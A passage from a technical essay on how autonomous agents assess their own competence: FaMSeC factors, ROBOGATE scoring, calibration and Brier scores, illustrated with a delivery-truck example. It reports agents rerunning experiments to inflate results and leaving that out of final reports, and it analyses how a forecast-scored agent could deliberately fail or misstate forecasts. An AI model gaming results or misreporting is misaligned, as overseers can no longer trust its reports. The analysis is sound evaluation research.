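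A designer could instead treat any solver quality of 1 or more as full confidence. Someone would then have to decide what shortfall in solver quality is as serious as a given shortfall in outcomes, and Israelsen and colleagues offer no method for deciding this.

Taking the minimum has other problems even on a common scale. Under FaMSeC, past performance should be low on a first run, so every new truck would get a low summary score. The unconverged policy and the impossible road network would both get −1, which hides the difference between them. Random error also lowers the minimum. If five scores are all truly 0.5 and each has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the lowest will average about 0.27.

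### Weighted sums and the ROBOGATE score

A weighted sum uses every score, but a good result on one measure can offset a bad result on another. Rabanser and colleagues average three dimensions of reliability with equal weights and treat safety as a separate constraint. Suppose an agent causes the most severe grade of harm in 1 per cent of its tasks, which gives it a safety score of 0.99. If safety made up a quarter of the average, this harm would lower the total by only a quarter of a percentage point. Rabanser and colleagues also advise people to look at the individual measures that matter for their application.

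ROBOGATE includes safety in its sum but scores it all or nothing. Kim calls the result a Confidence Score and intends it as a single measure, from 0 to 100, of readiness to deploy. A robot that collides even once loses all 25 points for safety, so it can't score above 75. The table applies the published formulas to two invented robots. One never collides but fails half its runs, including half the edge cases, which are unusual conditions such as very small or transparent objects. The other collides once in 100 runs, in ordinary conditions, and succeeds in the rest. Both are as fast as the baseline controller, which succeeds every time.

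| Component | Maximum points | Rule | Fails half its runs | Collides once in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30 | Success rate divided by 0.92, up to 1 | 16.3 | 30.0 |
| Cycle time | 20 | Falls with the relative difference from the baseline's time | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Collisions | 25 | Full points for none, otherwise zero | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Edge cases | 15 | Success rate on edge cases | 7.5 | 15.0 |
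| Change from baseline | 10 | 1 plus the change in success rate | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Total | 100 | | 73.8 | 74.9 |

The totals are almost equal, although one robot fails fifty times as often as the other. If the baseline controller also failed half its runs, the robot that fails half the time would score 78.8, because the last component is higher when the baseline is weaker. A robot that stood still for 4.1 seconds, the baseline's average time, and then gave up would score 45.

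Kim gave a score of 49 to the version of GR00T that completed none of the 68 scenarios, and argues that the score still distinguishes safer failures from more dangerous ones. That distinction is useful to a developer, since another model with no successes collided in 66 scenarios and scored 1, but the score is misleading as a measure of readiness to deploy. The published scores also don't follow from the published formulas. A robot with no successes can score at most 45 against a baseline that always succeeds, not 49. The scripted controller succeeded every time and should have scored at least 80 whatever its speed, but Kim reports 76.

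As well as the sum, Kim uses a separate test that a robot passes only if it meets all five thresholds, including a success rate of at least 92 per cent, no collisions, and no more than 3 per cent of objects dropped. Both invented robots fail this test, and that result is a better basis for a decision than their totals. But a pass-or-fail test doesn't show by how much a robot passed or failed, and the chance of meeting a no-collision rule depends on the length of the test. A robot that collides once in 100 runs on average has a 50 per cent chance of completing 68 runs without a collision, but only a 5 per cent chance of completing 300 without one.

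### Learned combinations

A designer can fit the weights to outcomes instead of choosing them. Kim does this for a related problem, using 20,000 simulated runs of one robot arm to predict failure from conditions such as friction and the object's mass. Given one failed run and one successful run, the fitted model rates the failed one as riskier 78 per cent of the time. Fitting can also correct a designer's intuition. For example, the number of obstacles had no clear effect on failure once the model accounted for the other conditions.

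Israelsen and colleagues suggest that a learned model could exploit the dependencies between FaMSeC's factors, but they have not built one. The model would need interaction terms, which let the weight of one score depend on the value of another, because a high outcome score should count for less when model validity is low. With five scores, ten pairwise interactions and a constant, it would have 16 coefficients. A common rule of thumb is to have ten failures per coefficient, which here means 160 captures. If the gang catches the truck on 5 per cent of its runs, the depot would need data from about 3,200 runs.

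Simulated deliveries would be cheaper, but any errors in the simulator would carry over into the fitted weights. Weights from real deliveries can also go out of date. If the depot fitted them before the gang changed its tactics, the combined score would stay high during the ambush unless one of its inputs responded to the change.

### Checking the factors in order

Israelsen and colleagues allow for a summary that reflects the asymmetry between the factors, which could use the chain as a sequence of checks. The depot would first check whether the MDP represents the intended task, then whether the model fits recent deliveries, and would use the outcome forecast only if both checks passed. It would check solver quality only if the forecast was poor, to decide whether to give the planner more time or cancel the run. In the ambush example, the depot would withdraw the forecast as soon as the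 model check failed, instead of averaging a bad score with two good ones. Similarly, the surprise-triggered robots described earlier make a new forecast when a prediction fails.

This method needs no common scale and keeps the cause of a problem visible. However, it requires a threshold for each check, and a score just below a threshold has the same effect as one far below it. If the checks on intent and the model each wrongly reject 5 per cent of sound forecasts, independently of each other, the depot will withdraw about one sound forecast in ten. The check on intent will often return "unknown" because there is no measure of coverage, and the dispatcher must then decide whether to go ahead without that check.

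## Learned agents that have no separate model and solver

To use FaMSeC's factors, an engineer must be able to identify a planner's model, solver and rewards. Many newer systems don't have these as separate parts. In a vision-language robot policy, such as the GR00T model that completed none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios, one neural network turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Similarly, a language-model agent takes in a request and the history so far, then generates its next action, such as a web search or a database command.

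Suppose the bakery buys a truck of this kind. Its network has learned from thousands of recorded deliveries to turn camera images, sensor reports and the dispatcher's instruction into steering commands. The network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may encode something like a road map and an estimate of the gang's habits, but nobody can read a transition probability or a reward from them.

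### What is left of the five factors

| Factor | What changes for a learned agent | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | The formula still works, but the agent simulates no runs | A simulator or a learned world model |
| Solver quality | Merges with model validity | A simulator and a second agent for comparison |
| Model validity | The agent makes no explicit predictions to test | Separate checks, or a separate network that predicts |
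| Intent alignment | There is no formal task to compare with the request | People's judgements of its behaviour |
| Past performance | Nothing | A record of outcomes |

Solver quality and model validity merge because the same weights both model the world and choose actions. If the truck drives into the ambush, its network may have underestimated the danger, or it may have detected the danger and still chosen badly. With a separate planner, an engineer can test the solver by giving it more time while keeping the model fixed. Many language-model agents allow a rough version of this test because they can generate more or less intermediate reasoning before acting. If more reasoning improves the results, the agent was stopping too soon. If it doesn't, the agent may still have either underestimated the danger or chosen badly despite detecting it.

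The solver quality formula uses only rewards, so an evaluator could still apply it to two learned trucks in the same simulator. A low score would mean that one truck drives worse than the other, for whatever reason.

Learned agents have no separate task specification to check for intent alignment. The restatement methods described earlier translate the specification that a planner will use. A learned agent can also describe its task on request, but the description is newly generated text, and nothing guarantees that the network's actions will follow it.

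Some learned systems keep the model and solver separate. The drone in the 2025 aircraft study, for example, has a learned model of its motion but a conventional planner, so an engineer can still test each independently.

### Computed scores and generated statements

An engineer can recompute the long road's outcome score of 0.79 from the log of simulated runs, find the captures that lowered it, and see how it would change if captures were more common. When a language model writes that it is 80 per cent confident, it generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, rather than calculating it from a set of runs. The number may still be informative, because training can link such statements to real chances of success, but only comparing them with outcomes can show whether it has.

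A score can have a traceable source and still measure the wrong thing. Before a language model generates each word, it computes a probability p for every candidate. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p ln p, is high when the model has many plausible options and low when one dominates. Suppose a truck driven by such a model reaches a fork where both roads are safe and gives each the same probability, so the entropy is 0.69. At the next fork, it gives 99 per cent to the road with an ambush, and the entropy falls to 0.06. Anyone who reads low entropy as confidence will trust the truck more at the second fork, where it is almost certain to take the dangerous road.

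*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) compares entropy with stated confidence as predictors of success in a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, acting in three text-based environments. The measure is the chance that a step from a successful attempt gets a higher score than a step from a failed one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Before training that rewarded accurate confidence, low entropy predicted success better than stated confidence in all three environments. After that training, the order reversed. In a simulated online shop, stated confidence reached 0.85 and entropy only 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Training had cut the entropy about sixfold, and it was now lowest on steps from failed attempts. An alarm that uses high entropy to detect failure in one version of an agent could therefore flag the steps more likely to succeed in the next version.

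### Forecasts from a learned world model

Outcome assessment needs simulated runs, which the agent itself doesn't make. Engineers can restore it by training a second network, called a world model, on recorded runs to predict what will follow each action. The software can then simulate deliveries as a planner would, with the truck's policy choosing each action and the world model predicting the next situation. The Boulder group's 2022 work with deep generative models used this method, which treats the policy as a black box.

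The resulting score is computed and traceable, but it depends on the second network. This is especially a problem when the policy works from camera images, because the world model then has to generate images or a compressed version of them. Small flaws accumulate over a long run. After fifty steps, the policy may be responding to blurred roads unlike anything its real cameras would show. The forecast could then be wrong even if the policy drives well on real images and the world model predicts single steps accurately.

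A world model that outputs probabilities accounts for chance, such as which way the gang will turn, but not necessarily for what it hasn't learned. On a type of road missing from its training data, it will still output a distribution, which may be narrow and wrong.

### Disagreement among several networks

One way to detect inputs that the training data cover poorly is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to agree where the data are plentiful and differ where the data are sparse or missing.

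Suppose five world models estimate the risk of capture on a particular road. On a dry day, all five put it at 30 per cent. On a wet day, their estimates are 5, 10, 30, 45 and 60 per cent. The average is 30 per cent on both days, so a display that showed only the average would treat them alike. The variance of a single delivery's outcome separates them:

total variance = average of p(1 − p) + variance of p across the networks

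The total is 0.21 on both days. On the dry day, all of it comes from chance. On the wet day, 0.167 comes from chance and 0.043 from disagreement, and only the disagreement would shrink if the engineers collected more data on wet roads. A dispatcher who sees the disagreement knows that the 30 per cent for the wet day is close to a guess.

Disagreement among the networks reveals unfamiliar inputs but not changes that are absent from the inputs. If all five networks learned from deliveries made before the ambush, and the road looks unchanged, all five will estimate the risk at about 5 per cent.

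An evaluator also has to choose which of the networks' outputs to compare. Disagreement about the predicted outcome is more relevant than disagreement about the action. For example, several copies of the truck's policy might split evenly between two equally safe roads, which would look like serious uncertainty even though every copy would deliver the doughnuts. The amount of training is another obstacle, since five full networks need five times as much as one. Versions that share most of one network need less training, but they are less independent, which makes their disagreement less informative.

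### Repeated attempts by the same agent

Engineers can also run one agent several times on the same task. Rabanser and colleagues did this five times per task for 15 language models on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing and handling files, and τ-bench simulates customer service, with refunds and changes to bookings. Where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed on a task, its consistency is

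C = (2p̂ − 1)²

Five successes in five runs give a consistency score of 1, four give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Five failures also give 1, so consistency can't be used as a measure of confidence without the success rate. Five runs are also very few. If all five succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

Consistency was low across all the models, even though the researchers turned off random word choice wherever they could. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding differences and the load on the provider's servers. A single success is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the same task again. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

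The agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, so comparing sampled plans step by step would exaggerate the uncertainty. Repeating one instruction word for word can understate it, because some models' success rates changed when the researchers paraphrased the request. Varying the wording across samples better predicts how an agent will perform with real users.

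Repeated attempts require a task that can be restarted, which usually means using a simulator. The bakery can't send out the same doughnuts five times. It could have the truck draft five plans without driving, but if the network underestimates the danger of the ambush, all five may take the long road.

### Asking for confidence before, during and after

Elicited confidence is the number an agent gives when asked how likely it is to be right. Rabanser and colleagues asked for it after the agent had finished. Recent models' confidence matched their success rates noticeably better than older models' did, and Claude models were among the strongest. Newer models also got better at telling their successes from their failures on τ-bench, but not on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than their predecessors. Faulty answer keys can distort such results. The researchers used only 26 of τ-bench's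 50 airline tasks because the rest contained errors. On the full set, the agents looked more overconfident because the benchmark marked some confident, correct work as wrong.

Confidence reported after a task can help someone decide whether to check the result, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong refund. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models for their confidence at every stage. Eight recent models, all of which accept both images and text, controlled a simulated person in furnished rooms. They attempted 100 tasks, ranging from a single wave to a sequence of finding a mop, cleaning a stain and sitting down. In about half of the runs, the simulator interfered at least once, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding.

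Before each task, the agent predicted which of its requirements it would meet. At each step, it reported which requirements it had met so far, whether its last action had made progress, and what final result it now expected. Afterwards, it judged what it had achieved. With each report, it gave its confidence that the report was exactly right. This differs from confidence in success, since an agent could be 90 per cent confident that it would fail.

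The table gives the range across the eight models. The error is the average gap, in percentage points, between stated confidence and how often the reports were right. The correction column shows this gap after the researchers adjusted the stated confidence using results from other tasks. The last column gives the chance that a correct report had higher confidence than an incorrect one.

| Report | Error | Error after correction | Correct ranked above incorrect |
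|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast before the task | 14–55 | 7–13 | 0.72–0.87 |
| Progress so far | 5–23 | 4–9 | 0.63–0.93 |
| Effect of the last action | 6–30 | 0–7 | 0.53–0.83 |
| Forecast during the task | 9–45 | 4–8 | 0.72–0.81 |
| Judgement afterwards | 9–35 | 9–14 | 0.69–0.86 |

The raw confidence scores were mostly too high, but before a task started, every model gave higher confidence to its correct forecasts than to its incorrect ones more often than chance would. Waiting until the end of the task did not reliably improve this ranking, which got better for five models and worse for three, even though the agents by then had the final image and a full history.

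The correction passes each stated confidence q through a fitted curve:

q̃ = σ(a logit(q) + b)

Here logit(q) is ln(q/(1 − q)), σ is its inverse, and a and b come from tasks with known outcomes. With a = 0.5 and b = −1, a stated 95 per cent becomes 62 per cent. The curve can lower every number, but it can't put two reports in a better order. For example, after correction, Gemini's reports on the effect of its last action had an error of only 0.03 points, yet they separated right from wrong barely better than guessing, because the corrected numbers were nearly all the same.

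Mistakes during a task are the most worrying for anyone who wants a truck to report trouble on the road. Late in the tasks, the models overestimated their progress by 11 to 22 percentage points. DeepSeek's model picked up a mop and correctly reported progress with 99 per cent confidence. The simulator then made it drop the mop, and it reported "no change", again with 99 per cent confidence. Such errors also spread to the agents' forecasts. When an agent wrongly reported progress and changed its forecast at the same step, its predicted completion rose by 31 points on average, while the forecast's accuracy fell by 27.

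### Training confidence on outcomes

A developer can also train an agent to state better numbers. In Hathidara's method, the agent writes a confidence from 0 to 100 beside every action. It attempts each training task six times, and the final result of an attempt, Y, labels all of its steps, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. For a stated confidence c, on a scale from 0 to 1, the agent earns

reward = 1 − (c − Y)²

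The best strategy is to state the true probability. If a delivery has a 70 per cent chance of success, stating 70 per cent earns an average score of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for stating 100 per cent and 0.75 for stating 50 per cent.

Hathidara trained the Qwen model this way in ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks where it succeeds about one time in five. Four versions of the reward cut the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12. Much of that came from the model becoming more pessimistic. Its average confidence fell from 48 per cent to between 8 and 16, and only 6 per cent of all steps belonged to successful attempts. High confidence also became a better indicator of success. The tenth of early steps with the highest confidence led to success 56 to 66 per cent of the time, up from 49. The model's success rate on the tasks hardly changed.

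Confidence stated during a task can seem more reliable than it is because failed and successful attempts differ in length. The ALFWorld figures imply that failed attempts had about four times as many steps as successful ones, so a late step usually belongs to a failed attempt. In a separate experiment on recorded attempts, a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained confidence in two of the three environments. Hathidara therefore also compared steps from the beginning of each attempt, where the step number does not help predict the outcome.

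Those comparisons show that the model mainly learned which tasks it tends to fail. On repeated attempts at the same ALFWorld task, its confidence didn't distinguish successes from failures any better than before. In a second game, TextWorld, it did improve at this during the first three steps. If a learned truck behaved as the model did in ALFWorld, it could warn the dispatcher that a town is difficult, but not that today's run is going wrong. The evidence comes from small models, with one training run for each version of the reward. Stronger agents may have less to gain or may learn more.

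This training bases the agent's statements, in a sense, on the record of its training attempts, so they can go out of date when the gang changes its tactics.

### Reporting "blocked" instead of a number

*iAm.md* (Guarino, Musumeci and colleagues, 2026) uses no confidence numbers. The system generates a text file that describes a particular robot, including its joints, sensors, software functions and anything still unknown. A language-model agent receives this file with each request. It checks whether a map of observed objects contains those mentioned in the request, whether the robot has the necessary parts, and whether the relevant software is running. It then goes ahead or reports that the task is "blocked".

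An engineer can trace such a report to a line in the file or a missing object. The file also separates a command's completion from its physical result. For the robot in the study, a successful gripper command shows only that the gripper closed within its tolerances. No sensor could establish whether the robot is still holding the object, so the file lists that as unknown. An agent that had only the success message might wrongly report that the robot had grasped the object.

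In simulation, the researchers asked an agent to write a program that would pick up a drink can and place it on a sofa. The agent with the file had a working program after 50 minutes, while another copy without it had not achieved a verified grasp after 110 minutes. Each condition was run once, and the comparison tested only whether the file helps an agent build a program. Testing the self-assessment would require a mix of possible and impossible requests and a count of how often "blocked" was right. A yes-or-no check also doesn't estimate the probability of success. Even with the file, only four of ten grasp attempts succeeded on a task that the robot could do.

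### When agents grade their own work

A learned agent that reports on its own success is also judging its own work, and recent tests suggest treating such reports with caution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a better way of training language models. Both agents reran almost identical experiments so that luck would make their methods look better. Their working notes show that they recognised this would inflate the results, and one described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". That agent's final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and the other's left them out. An evaluator who read only the final reports would have missed the evidence in the notes.

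Agents make other errors without any such awareness. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that in an experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low, and 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. The agent then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. Asking it how confident it was would probably not have exposed the mistake, because its reply would have been based on the same misreading.

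Even the strongest models produce work that a careful grader would reject. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch AI's standard for its employees on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. A model that grades its own work may be too lenient, because models can be biased towards their own output. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models in which Jinming Yang and colleagues found that greater capability doesn't reduce this bias and can make it worse.

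Such a bias does less harm when an agent ranks its own plans than when it decides whether to hand over control. If a learned truck rates all its plans 15 points too high, it can still rank them correctly, so the dispatcher can use the ratings to choose among them. But if the truck's best plan deserves 65 and the dispatcher's deserves 75, the truck will rate its own at 80 and keep control when it should hand over. A fixed correction would solve this only if the bias is the same for good and bad plans. An outside grader is safer for deciding who should do a task, and it should not be a copy of the agent. EmbodiedMonitor used one of its eight test models to sort all eight models' false reports of progress by cause, which is a reason to treat that breakdown with some care.

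### The case for and against elicited confidence

Elicited confidence requires only one extra question and no simulator. It works for any task that someone can describe, even if nobody has built a model of it. It can also reflect information that a designer left out. For example, a planner with no variable for potholes can't account for them, but a language model might lower its confidence if the dispatcher's message includes "the long road is badly potholed". For an office task such as handling a refund, elicited confidence may be the only forecast available before the work starts.

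A drawback of using the confidence an agent states is that the number has no traceable source. If a planner's outcome score is low, the other factors can help the dispatcher decide whether to allow more computing time, update the map or cancel the run. A bare "60 per cent" doesn't help with that decision. The dispatcher can ask the agent for reasons, which are often more useful than the number because someone can check them. In EmbodiedMonitor, one agent reported that it was probably done eating because its hand was empty, while the bread lay in plain view on the floor. But the reasons are generated text too, and they may not be what determined the number.

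Because a learned agent's confidence number has no identifiable source, it is also hard to tell when the number has stopped being reliable. If a planner changes, an engineer can examine which part of the calculation is affected. But if a learned agent is updated, or even if the question is worded differently, the engineer can only check whether "80 per cent" still means the same thing by collecting new outcomes.

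## Testing the scores against what happens

A planner's calculated score and a language model's stated confidence need the same test, which is to record the score before each run, record afterward whether the run met the standard, and compare the two over many runs. A high score alone does not show that a system is reliable, because the system may be overconfident. Israelsen and colleagues compare such overconfidence to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at a task overrate their ability.

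### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Forecasts are calibrated if they match the observed success rates, so that about 80 per cent of runs with an 80 per cent forecast succeed. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To calculate it, the evaluator sorts runs into bins by forecast, finds the gap between the average forecast and the success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of runs in its bin.

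Discrimination is the ability of the forecasts to separate successes from failures. As in the earlier tests of language models, it is measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues print gives no credit for ties, so a system that always gives the same forecast would score 0 instead of 0.5.

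The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasting, reflects both properties:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast, and o is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Zero is perfect, and a system that always forecasts 0.5 gets 0.25. The score splits into three terms:

Brier score = average of (f − s)² − average of (s − b)² + b(1 − b)

In this formula, s is the success rate among runs with the same forecast, and b is the success rate over all runs. The first term penalizes poor calibration. The second rewards sorting runs into groups with different success rates. The third depends only on the tasks, so it is the same for every forecaster.

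Suppose half of the truck's deliveries are easy, with a 90 per cent chance of success, and half are hard, with a 30 per cent chance. The overall success rate is 60 per cent.

| Forecasts for easy and hard deliveries | Calibration penalty | Credit for sorting | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.81 |

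The constant forecast of 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which runs to cancel. The overconfident system in the last row is badly calibrated, yet it has the better Brier score because it assigns higher probabilities to easy deliveries than to hard ones. An engineer can correct those probabilities later, but no correction to the constant forecast would separate the easy deliveries from the hard ones.

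The third term makes Brier scores hard to compare across tasks. On a road where 95 per cent of runs succeed, a constant forecast of 0.95 scores 0.05, which looks much better than the 0.15 in the table. A fair comparison is between a system and a constant forecast on the same tasks. Rabanser and colleagues describe their reliability measures as independent of accuracy, but their main measure of predictability is 1 minus the Brier score. An agent that always forecasts its average success rate would score 0.95 on this measure if that rate were 95 per cent, and 0.76 if it were 60 per cent.

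### Turning factor scores into success rates

These tests need probabilities, but most of FaMSeC's scores are on other scales. The probability-only version of outcome assessment converts directly to a probability using p = (1 + I_O)/2. For the other scores, an engineer has to look up how often runs with a given score succeeded.

Putting the scores into words does not solve the problem. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, the robot reported outcome scores between −0.25 and 0.25 as "fair", scores from 0.25 to 0.75 as "good", and higher scores as "very good". These cut-offs are not based on success rates. The short road at the fork, with a 70 per cent chance of delivery, scores 0.26 and would count as "good", while the task described earlier that fails nine times in ten scores 0.82 and would count as "very good".

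Two standard methods fit a curve that maps scores to success rates. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, much like the correction for stated confidence described earlier. Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing step function closest to the outcomes, which lets it follow more shapes but requires more data.

The forecasts for Cao and colleagues' robot arm had an expected calibration error of 24.4 percentage points. Platt scaling reduced it to 1.8 points and isotonic regression to 3.1, while discrimination stayed at 0.774 with either method. When the researchers instead used the curve-fitting data to train the forecaster, discrimination rose to 0.886, but the calibration error was still 17.1 points. Extra outcomes can therefore improve either property, and a team with few outcomes has to decide which it needs more.

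Curve fitting works poorly when a higher score doesn't mean a better chance of success. The margin version of outcome assessment gives 0 to a task that succeeds nine times in ten and 0.82 to one that fails nine times in ten. If a depot had equal numbers of both, isotonic regression would assign each a 50 per cent chance of success, hiding the difference between them. Solver quality can predict success only in combination with other scores, because an optimal solver scores 1 even on a road network where every delivery fails.

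A curve can also fail when conditions change. Suppose the depot finds that runs with an outcome score of 0.79 succeed 95 per cent of the time. The gang then sets its ambush on the long road, and only 70 per cent of runs there succeed. The planner's model hasn't changed, so the score is still 0.79 and the curve still gives 95 per cent. The expected Brier score on that road rises from 0.05 to 0.27, whereas a forecast of 70 per cent would get 0.21.

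### Ground truth for solver quality and model validity

Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the Brier score could also test the solver quality and model validity metrics, given suitable ground truth. But the outcome of a delivery doesn't show how good the solver or the model was, so an evaluator first has to define an event that each metric should predict.

For solver quality, the event could be that the truck's policy comes within 50 points of the optimal one. On small networks, the depot can check this with value iteration. On larger ones, it could test whether ten times as much search raises the success rate by at least five percentage points. This test is more relevant to the dispatcher's decision, because a low solver quality score is mainly a reason to allow more computing time.

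No model of a town is exactly true, so a score for model validity has to be tested against whether the model makes a specific error that matters. For example, the event could be that the success rate over the next 100 runs differs from the model's forecast by more than ten points. Checking whether that event occurs takes 100 runs, so testing the score on 50 such events takes 5,000 runs.

Researchers can get answers faster by planting faults, as Conlon and colleagues did with the rough ground and the missing wall. They can then count how often a faulty model scores lower than a sound one. This tests only the kinds of fault they thought to plant.

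### How FaMSeC studies tested their forecasts

Israelsen and colleagues cite three studies that used the Brier score to check outcome forecasts, including the 2022 work on autonomous vehicles by Conlon and colleagues. Another, *Competency Assessment for Autonomous Agents using Deep Generative Models*, compared three learned world models on two simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a moving cart and pushing a ball to a target with a jointed arm. Each model forecast the chance of success from 1,000 starting points. The researchers made some versions of the tasks harder by adding random noise to the actions or hiding the arm's strength from the models.

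| Task | Generative model with memory | Probabilistic model without memory | Deterministic model with memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole, no noise | 0.118 | 0.123 | 0.139 |
| Pole, noisy actions | 0.175 | 0.313 | 0.485 |
| Ball, no noise | 0.084 | 0.246 | 0.139 |
| Ball, noisy actions | 0.119 | 0.140 | 0.206 |
| Ball, hidden arm strength | 0.060 | 0.211 | 0.141 |

The generative model did best throughout, and its forecasts were the best calibrated on the ball task. The deterministic model can only forecast 0 or 1, so its Brier score equals the share of its forecasts that were wrong, which was nearly half on the noisy pole task. A constant forecast of 0.5 would have scored 0.25 on that task, better than the two models compared with the generative one.

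The generative model is harder to judge in absolute terms. Its best score, 0.060, is what a constant forecast would get if about 94 per cent of attempts succeeded. The outcomes also came from the same simulated environments the models had learned from. Acharya, Russell and Ahmed followed this study with *Learning to Forecast Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainties over Long Horizon Trajectories* (2023), the third that Israelsen and colleagues cite. Its method also allows for uncertainty in the world model's parameters, and its outcome forecasts were calibrated on two simulated problems.

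These Brier scores are evidence about the simulated success rates that outcome assessment uses as input. They do not validate the margin score, which also depends on reward sizes.

The group's check on the truck was weaker. Israelsen and colleagues settled the formulas before making the plot, described earlier, of scores and deliveries on 341 road networks, so they can't have tuned the formulas to fit it. But each "delivery" was a single draw from the same simulated rewards that the truck uses for its outcome score. If the model of the gang had been wrong, the error would have affected both the scores and the deliveries, and the plot would have looked just as good.

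### DARPA's four measures

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) has funded a broader approach to testing through its Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML) programme. According to DARPA's *CAML* page, the programme aims to make learning systems aware of their own competency, including how likely they are to succeed under specific conditions. DARPA asked its contractors to specify measures of how well a system assesses itself, and Israelsen and colleagues list four of them.

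*Measuring Competency of Machine Learning Systems and Enforcing Reliability* (Planer and Sierchio, 2022) reports results from a team at BAE Systems, a defence contractor. The team assessed a neural network that estimates the distance to obstacles for a simulated self-driving car. They generated 80,000 images in conditions such as rain, snow, dusk and night, and trained the network on half of them. A second system learned which conditions affect the network and used them to predict the network's performance and its "strategy", meaning the pattern of activity inside the network.

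| Measure | Question | BAE Systems' result |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Does the assessment capture everything that influences competence? | Over 95% |
| Correctness | Does it capture the effect of each influence? | 90% for a single predicted strategy, 100% for a distribution of strategies |
| Fidelity | Does it predict the level of competence accurately? | 80% from a summary of conditions, 99% from full detail |
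| Reliability | Does the system maintain the stated level? | No figure |

Coverage here concerns influences such as darkness, unlike coverage in intent alignment, which concerns what the user cares about. Researchers can measure this kind of coverage much more easily in a simulator, where they know which conditions they varied, than on a real road, where nobody has a full list of the influences.

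The fidelity figures are difficult to interpret. Planer and Sierchio based them on the Brier score, for which lower is better, so the percentages are presumably 1 minus that score. If so, 80 per cent corresponds to a Brier score of 0.20. Forecasting a 72 per cent chance of success every time would get that score if the network met the standard 72 per cent of the time. Even the 99 per cent figure would be unremarkable if the network met the standard 99 per cent of the time, because a constant forecast would do as well.

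In Planer and Sierchio's example of a reliability requirement, an operator needs the network to detect 99 per cent of obstacles in time when it is sunny. If the second system predicts that the network is likely to fail, it suggests an alternative. This is sensible in use, but if the operator takes the alternative, there is no outcome to check the prediction against, as with the deliveries a truck refuses.

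### When the score becomes a target

The Brier score measures how accurate a truck's forecasts are, not how often it succeeds. A truck that the gang catches on every run gets a perfect score if it always forecasts that it will be caught. This is harmless while the score is only a test, but dangerous if engineers train or select trucks by it.

Suppose a truck has a 70 per cent chance of success and reports that figure. Its expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If it instead drives straight to the gang and forecasts a zero chance of success, it gets a perfect score of 0.

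The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an honest report gets the best expected score. For a true chance p and a report q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

If p is fixed, the best report is q = p. But a truck controls its own driving, so it can also change p. The first term is zero when success is either certain or impossible, and failure is usually much easier to guarantee. If a truck's chance of success is below 50 per cent, any small drop in that chance improves its expected score. If training favours low Brier scores, it will favour a plan that succeeds 10 per cent of the time (expected score 0.09) over one that succeeds 60 per cent of the time (0.24), even if the truck isn't scheming.

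The broken assumption is that the forecaster cannot affect the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of it to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. DARPA's measures met this assumption because they were for agents that did not use their competency reports to improve their performance. If the reports do not influence the driving, a truck's chance of success is the same whatever it reports, so the Brier score is a fair test.

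People's reactions can also violate the assumption. Suppose the dispatcher sends an escort whenever the truck reports less than 50 per cent, and the truck succeeds 90 per cent of the time with an escort and 40 per cent without one. No report can then be correct, because any report below 50 per cent leads to a 90 per cent success rate and any other report leads to 40 per cent. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when predictions influence outcomes, the reports with the best expected score are generally not honest. If there are only two possible outcomes and the influence is limited, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best report as close as desired to an accurate one, but this is impossible with more than two outcomes. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits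 to the problem and constructs scoring rules that remove the incentive to manipulate the outcome.

Boeken and colleagues recommend a separate forecast for each possible response. A forecast of 40 per cent success alone and 90 per cent with an escort stays correct whatever the dispatcher decides. However, ordinary scoring rules still don't guarantee honest forecasts. Suppose a truck would succeed 60 per cent of the time on road A and 10 per cent on road B. If it reports both figures accurately, the dispatcher chooses road A and the truck's expected score is 0.24, where lower is better. If it reports zero for road A, the dispatcher chooses road B, the expected score falls to 0.09, and nobody tests the false forecast for road A.

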